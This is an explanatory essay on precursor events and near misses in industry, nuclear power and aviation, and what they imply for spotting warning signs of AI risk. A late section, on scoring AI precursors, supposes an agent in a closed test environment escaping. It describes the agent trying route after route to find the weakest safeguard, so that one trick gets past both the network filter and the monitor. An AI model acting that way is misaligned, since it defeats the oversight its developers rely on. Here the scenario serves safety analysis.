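# Precursor events in other technologies and warning signs of AI risk

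## How a small event can warn of a large one

Large accidents in technology often follow smaller ones that happened in partly the same way. If a lorry's brakes fail on an empty road, there may be no harm, but most of the same sequence on a crowded road could kill people. Safety engineers call the smaller event a precursor event, meaning one that contains part of the chain of failures that could lead to a much larger accident. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies record and study such events, and governments have sometimes responded to them with laws or treaties. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this history because they want to know whether AI will produce similar warning events and whether anyone would act on them.

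Researchers looking for warning signs of AI risk have two dangers in mind. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. In large-scale misuse, people use a capable system to cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Neither has happened on a catastrophic scale, so researchers cannot work out its frequency from past cases and instead study technologies with a longer record of accidents. People disagree about how much of what they learn there applies to AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that AI is so alien that safety has to be reinvented for it. They also reject the whole framing of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) from hypothetical AI systems, which they think distracts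 from how real organisations fail. So one can want AI developers to study old disasters without believing in the most extreme AI scenarios.

### The terms

Definitions of a precursor vary in scope. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) limits the word to "events in the accident chain", but notes that other people also include organisational and cultural shifts, or even events outside the organisation. The Academy chose the narrow definition so that people could discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without counting the organisation itself as one. Under this definition, a leaking valve is a precursor but a cut in the maintenance budget is not, even if it contributed to the leak.

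A near miss is a precursor event that caused little or no harm because of chance or a remaining safeguard. Some precursors are not near misses. For example, a fire that kills two people can be a precursor of one that kills fifty. A warning indicator, which need not involve an accident, is a quantity or test result that people watch because they think a change in it signals rising danger.

"Warning shot" and "fire alarm" are terms from debates about AI and other threats to humanity, and both concern what people come to believe. In the broad sense, a warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger credible to people who could act on it. Definitions differ on how much harm the event must do. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes a definition from the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement,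 on which a warning shot is itself a global catastrophe. Chernobyl would not qualify, since AI Impacts rates its harm as catastrophic locally and significant regionally. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* uses the term in the opposite way, for a case where "nothing bad happened that time", and notes that when soldiers at a checkpoint kill the people in a car, nobody calls it a warning shot. It also argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, since one person may see a warning in what another considers a minor, easily patched bug.

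AI Impacts uses "warning sign" for events that raise concern regardless of how much harm they cause. Its list also includes "trigger event", a term from the theory of protest for a shocking and widely publicised incident that exposes a social problem. Another term on the list is "Sputnik moment", when a country realises that a competitor has an ability it lacks.

A fire alarm, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the phrase, is a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting now is socially acceptable. Common knowledge is stronger than wide knowledge: everyone knows the thing, and everyone knows that the others know it. The EA Forum gives a different version, in which the common knowledge is that the technology really does pose an existential risk. The two can come apart. Everyone in a smoky room may believe that there is a fire and still sit waiting for somebody else to stand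 up first. (Yudkowsky's own claim is that AI will have no such alarm.)

### Instructing engineers and persuading the powerful

A precursor can show engineers how a system fails, and it can persuade people with power to act. An event can do either without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because the famous cases tend to have done some of each.

AI Impacts has catalogued twelve events or kinds of event in six fields, from nuclear power to medical experiments on people. For each, it rates the harm done, describes the policies that followed, and rates how relevant the event was to the problem campaigners wanted solved. Eight are rated "high" for relevance. The two rated "low" are mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which AI Impacts lists as warning signs about genetically modified organisms. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, and Dolly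 harmed nobody, so neither could have taught a plant geneticist much about the safety of a modified crop. Yet between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries, campaigners got supermarkets to remove the products, and national bans grew into a de facto moratorium across the European Union. By contrast, AI Impacts finds no significant policy change from the hypothesis that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, although the pandemic killed millions. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States did too little harm to measure, but it reinforced a tightening of regulation that was already under way.

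The catalogue shows fairly clearly that harm, relevance and political response need not go together, but it cannot support much more than that. AI Impacts warns that only some of its cases rest on thorough studies. It lists the same political result under mad cow disease and under Dolly, so a reader cannot tell which event contributed to it, if either did. The catalogue also leaves out shocking events that activists never managed to use, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a warning leads to policy.

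*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a useful warning event must be one that people blame on AI, and that whether AI was actually responsible is "not critical". That may be right about politics, but rules written after an uninstructive event may address the wrong fault.

### What has to be true for precursors to help

Learning from precursors depends on four assumptions:

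- small and large accidents share causes;
- the small ones come first;
- someone sees them and reports them;
- there is time to respond before the large one.

In February 2003, the National Academy of Engineering began a project to examine a similar idea, the belief that signals before an accident "can and should be recognized". William Corcoran, a nuclear safety consultant who contributed to the project, observes in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) that experts and laypeople alike can pick out the precursors of a disaster afterwards. This is the main difficulty in testing the belief. Any complex plant constantly produces oddities, most of which lead to no accident, and after an explosion the few that mattered look obvious. A fair test therefore needs records from before the accident.

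The first assumption to test is that small and large events share causes, because being wrong about this does more damage than being wrong about the other assumptions. Unreported small events leave managers with less information than they could have, but if small events have different causes from large ones, managers can collect reports diligently, see the numbers improve and become confident without good reason.

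### Heinrich's ratio

H. W. Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, made the classic argument that minor and major accidents share causes. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn these proportions as a triangle or pyramid ever since.

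The reasoning behind it has some merit. Heinrich's *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper for colleagues in the insurance business, distinguishes a cause (an employee wilfully does something unsafe) from an accident (he collides with a fixed object) and an injury (he breaks an arm). If the cause produces the accident and luck then determines the injury, the 300 harmless accidents provide evidence, without anyone being hurt, about the process that will eventually break somebody's arm, and removing the cause prevents all 330 accidents.

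If a workplace has N accidents and each has the same chance p = 1/330 of causing a major injury, the expected number of major injuries is Np, and halving N halves it. But if there are several types of accident with different chances, the expected number is N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …, and the most frequent types need not contribute the most major injuries. For example, a hypothetical plant might have 1,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and five tank overfills, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 from slips and 0.5 from overfills. Halving the slips would cut the total number of accidents by about half but expected deaths by only about 8 per cent.

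The data behind the ratio are poorly documented. The safety engineer Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the original research and could not, and a co-author of the book's fifth edition told him that it relied entirely on the earlier editions. Heinrich also changed the claim between editions without explanation. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had "the same cause"; in the second, they were "of the same kind"; and in the third, they also involved the same person. He did not give the study's size, over 5,000 cases, until the fourth edition, 28 years after the first. Manuele points out that the ratio would then require files on more than 4,500 accidents in which nobody was hurt, and companies rarely kept such files.

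Manuele also applies the ratio to a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's figures, the worker has a 10 in 11 chance of no injury. This objection depends on the later wording, where the accidents are all of one kind. The 300 to 1 ratio might still be roughly right as an average over everything from stumbles to long falls, but nobody could use that average to choose which small accidents to study.

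Much of the later use of the ratio also rests on a misreading. By "major injury," Heinrich meant any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, and most of these were not deaths or even fractures. Trainers who put a fatality at the top of the pyramid are therefore claiming something Heinrich did not. In *Incident Reporting*, his university lecture slides, Johnson relabels the 300 as near misses and calls the figures "contentious" but acceptable as a rough estimate.

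Later evidence is mixed. Manuele cites American insurance figures for 1999 to 2003, when claims for serious injuries fell much less than claims for minor ones. Claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. But *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which used records from more than 25,000 establishments over 13 years, found that establishments with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death over time, and that the link weakened as the incidents got milder. This is the triangle pattern, although the triangle's shape depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity.

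This supports the idea that minor incidents can help predict fatal ones, but it does not test whether the two have the same causes. Dangerous work or careless management could produce more of both, in which case preventing minor incidents by handing out better gloves would do little to reduce deaths. Manuele himself allows an exception that seems about right. He says frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a high-energy source is present, such as heavy mobile equipment or live electrical contacts. In those settings, small and large events plausibly share a mechanism.

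### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, published its final report two years later. The accident is a good test because the refinery had a reassuring injury record, yet its own computers held records of precursors to this exact accident.

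Operators were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and the separate high-level alarm did not go off. Liquid spilled into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower, and its weight roughly tripled the pressure at the relief valves below. The valves opened for six minutes and sent the liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases. The drum's stack vented to the open air because nobody had ever connected it to a flare that would burn off the vapour. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and at 1:20 an idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapour. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from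 the drum.

BP's managers had judged safety mainly by personal injuries. In July 2004 the refinery reported its best ever rate of recordable injuries to the head of BP's refining business. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". Three people had died at the site in 2004, but the injury rate counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. According to the CSB, BP executives considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. A second inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found the same error across BP's American refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which covers leaks, overpressure, corrosion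 and other causes of fires and explosions. BP had taken its improvement in personal safety as evidence that process safety was good. The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

Meanwhile, other safety indicators at Texas City got worse between 2002 and 2004. Incidents in which material escaped from its equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Process safety specialists call this a lagging indicator because it counts failures that have already happened. The share of process safety tasks that staff had completed fell from 95 to 79 per cent. This is a leading indicator, which measures whether protective work is getting done.

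Other precursors were even closer. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report the high levels, and managers did not check the computer history. The blowdown system had also had eight earlier incidents. BP's databases omitted three and listed the other five as environmental releases. The company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

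At Texas City, only some of the small events shared causes with the explosion. Harmless overfills of a tower were highly informative about how an overfilled tower could explode, while injuries such as sprained ankles were almost irrelevant to both. The small events also came first and left time to act. According to the CSB, managers had been getting warnings of a possible catastrophe since 2002. The refinery's own health and safety manager recognized the danger at the time, writing in February 2005 that the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening". The failures were in reporting incidents and in being willing to act on the reports. A company plan from March 2005 listed as a risk that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

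Even perfect incident reporting would have missed some hazards, which are states of a system from which harm can follow. Kroll and colleagues object to treating accidents as a chain of precursors. They follow the systems safety tradition, which holds that accidents come from a combination of conditions, sometimes without any single part having failed, and therefore looks for hazards. At Texas City, the trailers used as offices were a hazard because they were parked 121 feet from an open vent stack. An incident log would not have recorded this, because nothing had gone wrong with the arrangement until the day of the explosion.

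## Nuclear power: Davis-Besse, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At Texas City, managers never checked the computer records of the overfilled tower. Nuclear engineers did investigate their best-known precursor, a small accident at Davis-Besse, and one of them correctly described how it could have become a large one. But his warning never reached the people running similar reactors, and the large accident happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then started a programme that estimates how close each precursor came to disaster.

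### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, has a pressurised-water reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). Water in a sealed loop carries heat from the reactor's core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. High pressure stops the water in the loop from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, maintains that pressure. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens. If it then fails to close, operators can shut a second valve, the block valve.

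On 24 September 1977 a false signal closed a valve that supplied water to the steam generators, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), which lists the most serious precursors at American reactors. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes what followed in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The steam generators stopped removing heat, so the water in the loop got hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened the relief valve. It opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open.

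The reactor was now leaking from the top of the pressuriser, and the instrument readings were confusing. Pressure was falling, as expected, but the water level in the pressuriser was rising. This can happen because water boils more easily at lower pressure, and steam forming elsewhere in the loop pushes water up into the pressuriser. Emergency pumps had started injecting cooling water, but the operators apparently took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they cut the injection back. About 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, they closed the block valve and ended the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so it had little heat to remove, and the event did no serious harm.

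B&W and the NRC both investigated the Davis-Besse event. Much of what is known about the warnings that followed comes from the *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), produced by the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed after the later accident. In an internal memo, a B&W engineer wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been left without water and the fuel damaged. A senior engineer at the company urged it to give operators clear instructions about emergency cooling. The Commission wrote that this warning "fell between the cracks". He had sent his memo 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, and it led to no new instructions.

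Other people saw the same problem. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed the puzzling combination of rising water level and falling pressure. B&W received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never passed his concern on to its customers.

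These people all wrote their warnings before the accident, so hindsight cannot explain them. Hindsight may still make the warnings look easier to pick out than they were, because the commission was looking for documents about one particular failure and the engineers' colleagues were not. But the system for picking them out was poor anyway. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants, and a summary could take months to reach the training department and might wait there for several more. The department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants.

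### The accident at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania, was also a B&W design. At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979 it lost the water supply to its steam generators, probably because of a fault in the equipment that purifies that water. The plant had had trouble with this equipment for 18 months. As at Davis-Besse, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened and then failed to close, but this time the leak lasted more than two hours.

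The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The emergency pumps started automatically and delivered 1,000 gallons a minute. When the operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising, they worried that the whole system was filling with water, a condition they had learned to avoid, and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was out of water for long periods. According to the Kemeny Commission, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

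The commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. Nobody could yet look inside the reactor, and an NRC study estimated that one process might have melted anywhere from zero to a few tons of fuel. Part of the core had in fact melted. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped from the plant, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling loop. The commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, and more if they could not.

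The plant had also had its own precursor. About a year earlier, the same reactor's relief valve had stuck open, and the plant responded by installing the light that later misled the operators. The light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. Relief valves had stuck open at B&W plants nine times before the accident, and B&W had not told its customers. A written procedure at Three Mile Island might have caught the leak. It required operators to shut the block valve if the pipe leading away from the relief valve got hotter than 130°F. But the pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks and they had left the block valve open, so they could have learned little from a hot pipe on the morning of the accident.

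Other inquiries blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators had made the mistakes but did not consider this the fundamental cause, because their training and written procedures had left them unprepared. It also criticised which accidents the industry had chosen to study. Regulators and designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe and assumed that a plant able to survive this could survive smaller leaks. But a large break needs a response so fast that it must be automatic, while a small leak can develop slowly and leave people time to make mistakes.

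WASH-1400, a major government-funded study of reactor risk, had already found that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could do as much damage to the core. The commission used the study's probabilities to calculate that the United States should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the about 400 reactor-years (years of operation added up across all reactors) it had accumulated by then. The industry therefore had both a general estimate that this kind of accident was due and a specific account of how it could happen, but the NRC made no systematic use of either.

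Eleven months after the Three Mile Island accident, a power failure at Crystal River in Florida disabled many of the instruments and caused a relief valve to open and stay open. According to the NRC, the operator correctly decided that he did not have enough information to justify stopping the emergency injection. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled inside the containment building, and the core was unharmed. Presumably the operator had learned from that accident, but he could have learned the same thing from the B&W memo without a reactor being damaged.

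### How the NRC scores a precursor

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme had two origins. In 1978 a committee reviewing WASH-1400 recommended analysing precursors with that study's methods. After the Three Mile Island accident, an inquiry for the NRC said that both the industry and the regulator had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The programme began in 1979.

Its basic tool is the event tree. An analyst starts with something going wrong, such as a stuck valve, and draws two branches at each safeguard, one where it works and one where it fails. Every path through the tree ends with the core either safe or damaged. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that path, then adds up the results for all the paths that end in damage to get the probability of core damage.

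Suppose a relief valve has stuck open. In a simplified, hypothetical event tree, operators fail to close the block valve 1 time in 10, and when they fail, the emergency injection also fails 1 time in 100. Core damage requires both failures, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the instruments are so confusing that operators who miss the stuck valve cut back the injection half the time, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is 50 times higher with the same equipment. An event tree drawn before Three Mile Island could have included every pump and valve and still badly underestimated the risk if the analyst assumed that operators could only help.

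To assess a real event, the analyst treats the safeguards that failed as certain to fail and leaves the others at their usual failure probabilities. The result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what went wrong. Some precursors involve no such event. For example, an emergency generator may turn out to have been broken for three months in which nobody needed it. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

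The NRC's web page on the programme, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, gives the cut-offs:

| Class | Probability of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|
| Precursor | at least 0.000001 (one in a million) |
| Important precursor | at least 0.0001 (one in 10,000) |
| Significant precursor | at least 0.001 (one in 1,000) |

For events that disturb a running plant, the first cut-off can be higher. The NRC calculates how dangerous it would be for that plant to lose its normal means of removing heat while all its safety equipment still worked, and the event has to be more dangerous than that. This rule excluded a March 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which scored six in a million against the plant's cut-off of 18 in a million.

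Plants must report certain kinds of event to the NRC. A national laboratory checks the reports against written criteria, and NRC analysts study those that remain using a computer model of the plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 165 reports for 2024, of which the laboratory's check removed 141. Nine of the remaining 24 events were precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection finding with no event report. The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The overall number of precursors showed no significant trend within that decade, but failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total on record.

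### From scores to an accident rate

Analysts can also use the scores to estimate how often a serious accident should happen. Suppose a group of reactors has three precursors in 100 reactor-years of operation, with scores of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The expected number of core-damage accidents is the sum, 0.0012. Dividing by 100 gives 0.000012 per reactor-year, or about one accident in 83,000 reactor-years.

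This avoids the main weakness of Heinrich's ratio, because each event has its own probability and a trivial fault hardly affects the total. But the total depends heavily on a few bad events. Without the first of the three, the estimated rate would fall by five-sixths. In the real data, two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. In both, the plant had lost its outside power supply.

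The scores of all the significant precursors that the NRC lists before 28 March 1979 add up to slightly under one expected core-damage accident, and one happened. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because two events contribute nearly three-quarters of the sum, and the NRC says that the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have overestimated some risks.

The scores are less useful for identifying the events people can learn the most from. Davis-Besse in 1977 scores 0.001, barely enough to count as significant. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, scores 0.4. An instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978 scores 0.3. If the NRC had had these scores in 1978 and ranked events by them, Davis-Besse would have been near the bottom of the significant ones. The low score is reasonable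 for a reactor at 9 per cent power. The B&W engineer's memo was valuable because he asked what would happen if the same sequence occurred at full power somewhere else, and a conditional probability for the original event does not cover that case.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list also comes from Davis-Besse, which appears on the list seven times. In early 2002 the plant reported corrosion of the reactor vessel's steel lid and leakage through cracked nozzles in it. If the lid had given way, the reactor would have needed its emergency cooling system. The NRC found two problems with that system as well. Debris could have clogged the sump from which the pumps would draw water, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating it. The combined score was 0.006, six times that of the stuck valve in 1977.

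Nothing had broken suddenly, and no safeguard had been needed. The corrosion was a hazard in Kroll and colleagues' sense, but their objection to relying on precursors is weaker against a programme that scores dangerous conditions as well as events. It still applies to conditions that nobody has found. The programme scored the corroded lid only after the corrosion was discovered, and no calculation could have included it while people believed the lid was sound.

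The NRC reports events of this severity to Congress as abnormal occurrences. Its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists none at a commercial nuclear plant, under criteria that the agency published in August 2025. From 1969 to 2023, the rate of precursors fell significantly. The true decline may be larger than the recorded one, because the screening rules of the 1970s and 1980s missed some failures that would count today. The NRC nonetheless advises against judging the safety of the country's reactors from precursors alone.

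### Domestic reform after one accident, treaties after the other

The Kemeny Commission called for fundamental changes in the organisation, practices and attitudes of the NRC and, to the extent that the companies it had studied were typical, of the industry. It thought that a long record without harm to the public had turned a belief in the safety of nuclear power into a conviction. It also found that the industry often raised and studied safety questions without settling them or telling the people who needed the answers. The NRC reformed operator training, emergency planning and control room design. In December 1979 the American nuclear companies set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which writes standards, inspects plants and compares their performance. Every company can see how its plants rank, so managers of a poorly performing plant face pressure from their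 peers as well as from the regulator.

Other governments followed the accident closely, and several reviewed their own plants, but no treaty resulted. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in the Soviet Union, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing at first and admitted the accident only under pressure from Sweden, where workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant had detected unusual radiation two days after the explosion. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed two treaties through the IAEA. One obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them,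 and the other arranges for countries to help each other in an emergency.

The most convincing explanation for the difference is that different bodies had the power to correct the faults each accident exposed. Three Mile Island exposed failures in training, control rooms and information sharing among American companies, which the NRC and the companies could correct without foreign cooperation. In 1986, Sweden could not order the Soviet Union to report its accidents, and no rule of international law required the Soviet Union to do so. Only an agreement between states could fill that gap. The treaties fit this explanation because they concern warning and assistance, and neither sets rules for building or running reactors.

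The size of the accident and the fallout abroad also mattered, as did the existence of an agency that both sides in the Cold War already belonged to. (A later section covers such conditions for international action.) Two cases are too few to separate these influences. But severity alone does not seem to be enough, because the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl and led only to a non-binding action plan.

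International changes to everyday plant operation after Chernobyl were voluntary. The world's nuclear operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied INPO's system of peer inspections and shared data. The reforms made after Three Mile Island therefore spread abroad only after a much worse accident gave companies elsewhere a reason to adopt them.

### The nuclear analogy in AI governance

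People who want to regulate AI often refer to nuclear technology, though they may mean very different parts of its history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it and sorts them into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The first three mostly concern weapons, including the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The works in the fourth area are the closest to the history told here. They are fairly new and, in Hatz's view, quite optimistic. Some propose that AI developers should have to show in advance that their risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. Others look to the nuclear industry's liability rules or incident reporting systems.

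Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software changes quickly and is much harder for inspectors to detect than uranium. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. There is no agreement about the dangers of AI like the one about nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Several of the works Hatz reviews also point out that the IAEA, a popular model for an AI agency, has had trouble enforcing its rules.

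Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear strategy offers concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, and the boldest proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold ones today. The differences can also be informative. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is worth finding out why.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support applying a particular nuclear method to AI. Hatz herself says that direct transfer requires much closer similarity. Her sample also leans towards people who find the comparison useful, because she included only works that use the nuclear case to draw lessons for AI and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. The review therefore shows how researchers use the analogy, but not how many experts accept it.

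### What precursor scoring would need from AI

Precursor scoring would be transferred directly from nuclear power to AI, so it matters how closely AI systems resemble nuclear plants. The NRC can score an event because its computer models record how each plant works, including which pump backs up which and how often each one fails. AI developers train a large model rather than assembling it from parts with known functions, and they cannot reliably work out from its internals what it will do in a new situation. Hatz notes that researchers who want to borrow from nuclear oversight see this "black box" problem as a reason to adapt that oversight for AI. AI models also change so fast that failure rates measured on one may not apply to its successor.

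Operating time is also harder to count for AI than for reactors. The United States had 72 operating reactors at the time of the Kemeny report, and the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* covers 95, so anyone can work out the reactor-years. An AI company could count the hours its AI agents (models that work through many steps using tools such as a browser) spend on tasks, but an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet is far less risky than an hour spent inside a power company's network. And once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody knows how many copies are running.

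The NRC also has an agreed end point, core damage, and WASH-1400 had mapped many of the paths to it before the precursor programme began. Researchers disagree about which AI catastrophes are plausible and how they would unfold. Until they agree on an end point, they cannot assign a conditional probability of reaching it after a given AI precursor.

The comparison works better for narrower accidents. Suppose a company tests an agent in a closed computer environment and wants to know how likely the agent is to get out. Engineers built the network filter, the monitoring software and the procedure for stopping a test, so they know how these are meant to work and can measure how often each one fails. They could draw an event tree that ends with the agent gaining access to an outside computer.

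Multiplying the failure rates could still give far too low a number. The NRC's models allow for failures with a common cause, such as a flood that disables two pumps. Unlike a flood, an agent trying to complete a task may try one route after another until it finds the weakest safeguard, and a trick that gets past the filter may also get past the monitor. The hypothetical tree for the stuck valve was wrong for a similar reason, because the same confusion led operators both to miss the leak and to cut back the cooling.

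Incident reporting would be easier to copy, since a company can write down what happened without calculating any probabilities. In one of the proposals that Hatz reviews, Ortega proposes that AI developers decide in advance which kinds of event they will have to report. The NRC's programme also starts from a written list, and its first check removes about 85 per cent of the reports before an analyst calculates anything.

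## Aviation: near-miss reporting and the Boeing 737 MAX

Babcock & Wilcox did not tell its customers that relief valves kept sticking open at its reactors, and airlines had a similar problem sharing warnings in 1974. Pilots at one US airline had learned of a dangerous misunderstanding on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. Six weeks later, another airline's crew made the same mistake and flew into a mountain. The accident led to a national system for collecting near-miss reports, which now receives around 10,000 a month. Some people expect AI to become safe the way flying did, so the system's strengths and limits matter.

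### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted from Washington National Airport to Dulles because of high crosswinds at National. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed the flight in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). When the flight was 44 miles from Dulles, a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that the crew could descend to 1,800 feet at once.

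The crew's chart had two drawings of the approach. The side view covered only the final part and gave an altitude of 1,800 feet. The overhead view showed that aircraft coming from a nearby radio beacon had to stay above 3,400 feet until they reached a point called Round Hill. The captain noticed the higher figure and discussed it with his crew, but decided that the clearance allowed them to go lower. The aircraft hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

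The controller had expected the crew to follow the altitudes on the chart. The captain believed that a controller watching him on radar would clear him for the approach without a restriction only if he could safely descend. The handbook of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, had different rules for "radar arrivals" than for other flights but did not define the term. About half an hour before the accident, another crew had received a similar clearance, asked what the minimum altitude was, and landed safely.

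The near miss had happened in October. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that makes the case for confidential reporting, identifies the airline as United. The United crew also descended to 1,800 feet too early, missed the mountain, and discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the approach after landing. They reported it to a programme United had started that January, which let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them. United then notified its pilots that the words "cleared for approach" generally left the crew responsible for their own altitude. United had no established way to pass the same warning to TWA's pilots.

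According to the NTSB, the airline also contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower, so the usual account, in which the warning stayed inside a single company, is only partly right. The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would from then on give this clearance about 30 miles out and follow the flights on radar when they had time. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline decided not to recommend any change to the FAA. This was a poor test, because a pilot asked to study a chart on the ground is less likely to misread it than a busy crew in cloud.

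The FAA had also known about the ambiguous wording for years. TWA itself had written to the agency in July 1970 that the situation was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but cancelled it less than six months later. The US Air Force raised the same problem and was still corresponding with the FAA about it ten days after the crash. FAA witnesses nevertheless told the NTSB that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected this and listed the agency's failure to resolve the confusion as a contributing factor.

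With a national reporting system, TWA's pilots could have learned about the near miss at Dulles. It is less clear that such a system would have led the FAA to fix a phrase that TWA had complained about four years earlier.

### A reporting system that the regulator does not run

The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975 but soon recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them. Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing had said that fear of punishment already kept people from reporting unsafe conditions. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot penalise pilots, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it, and NASA gets data on human error for its research.

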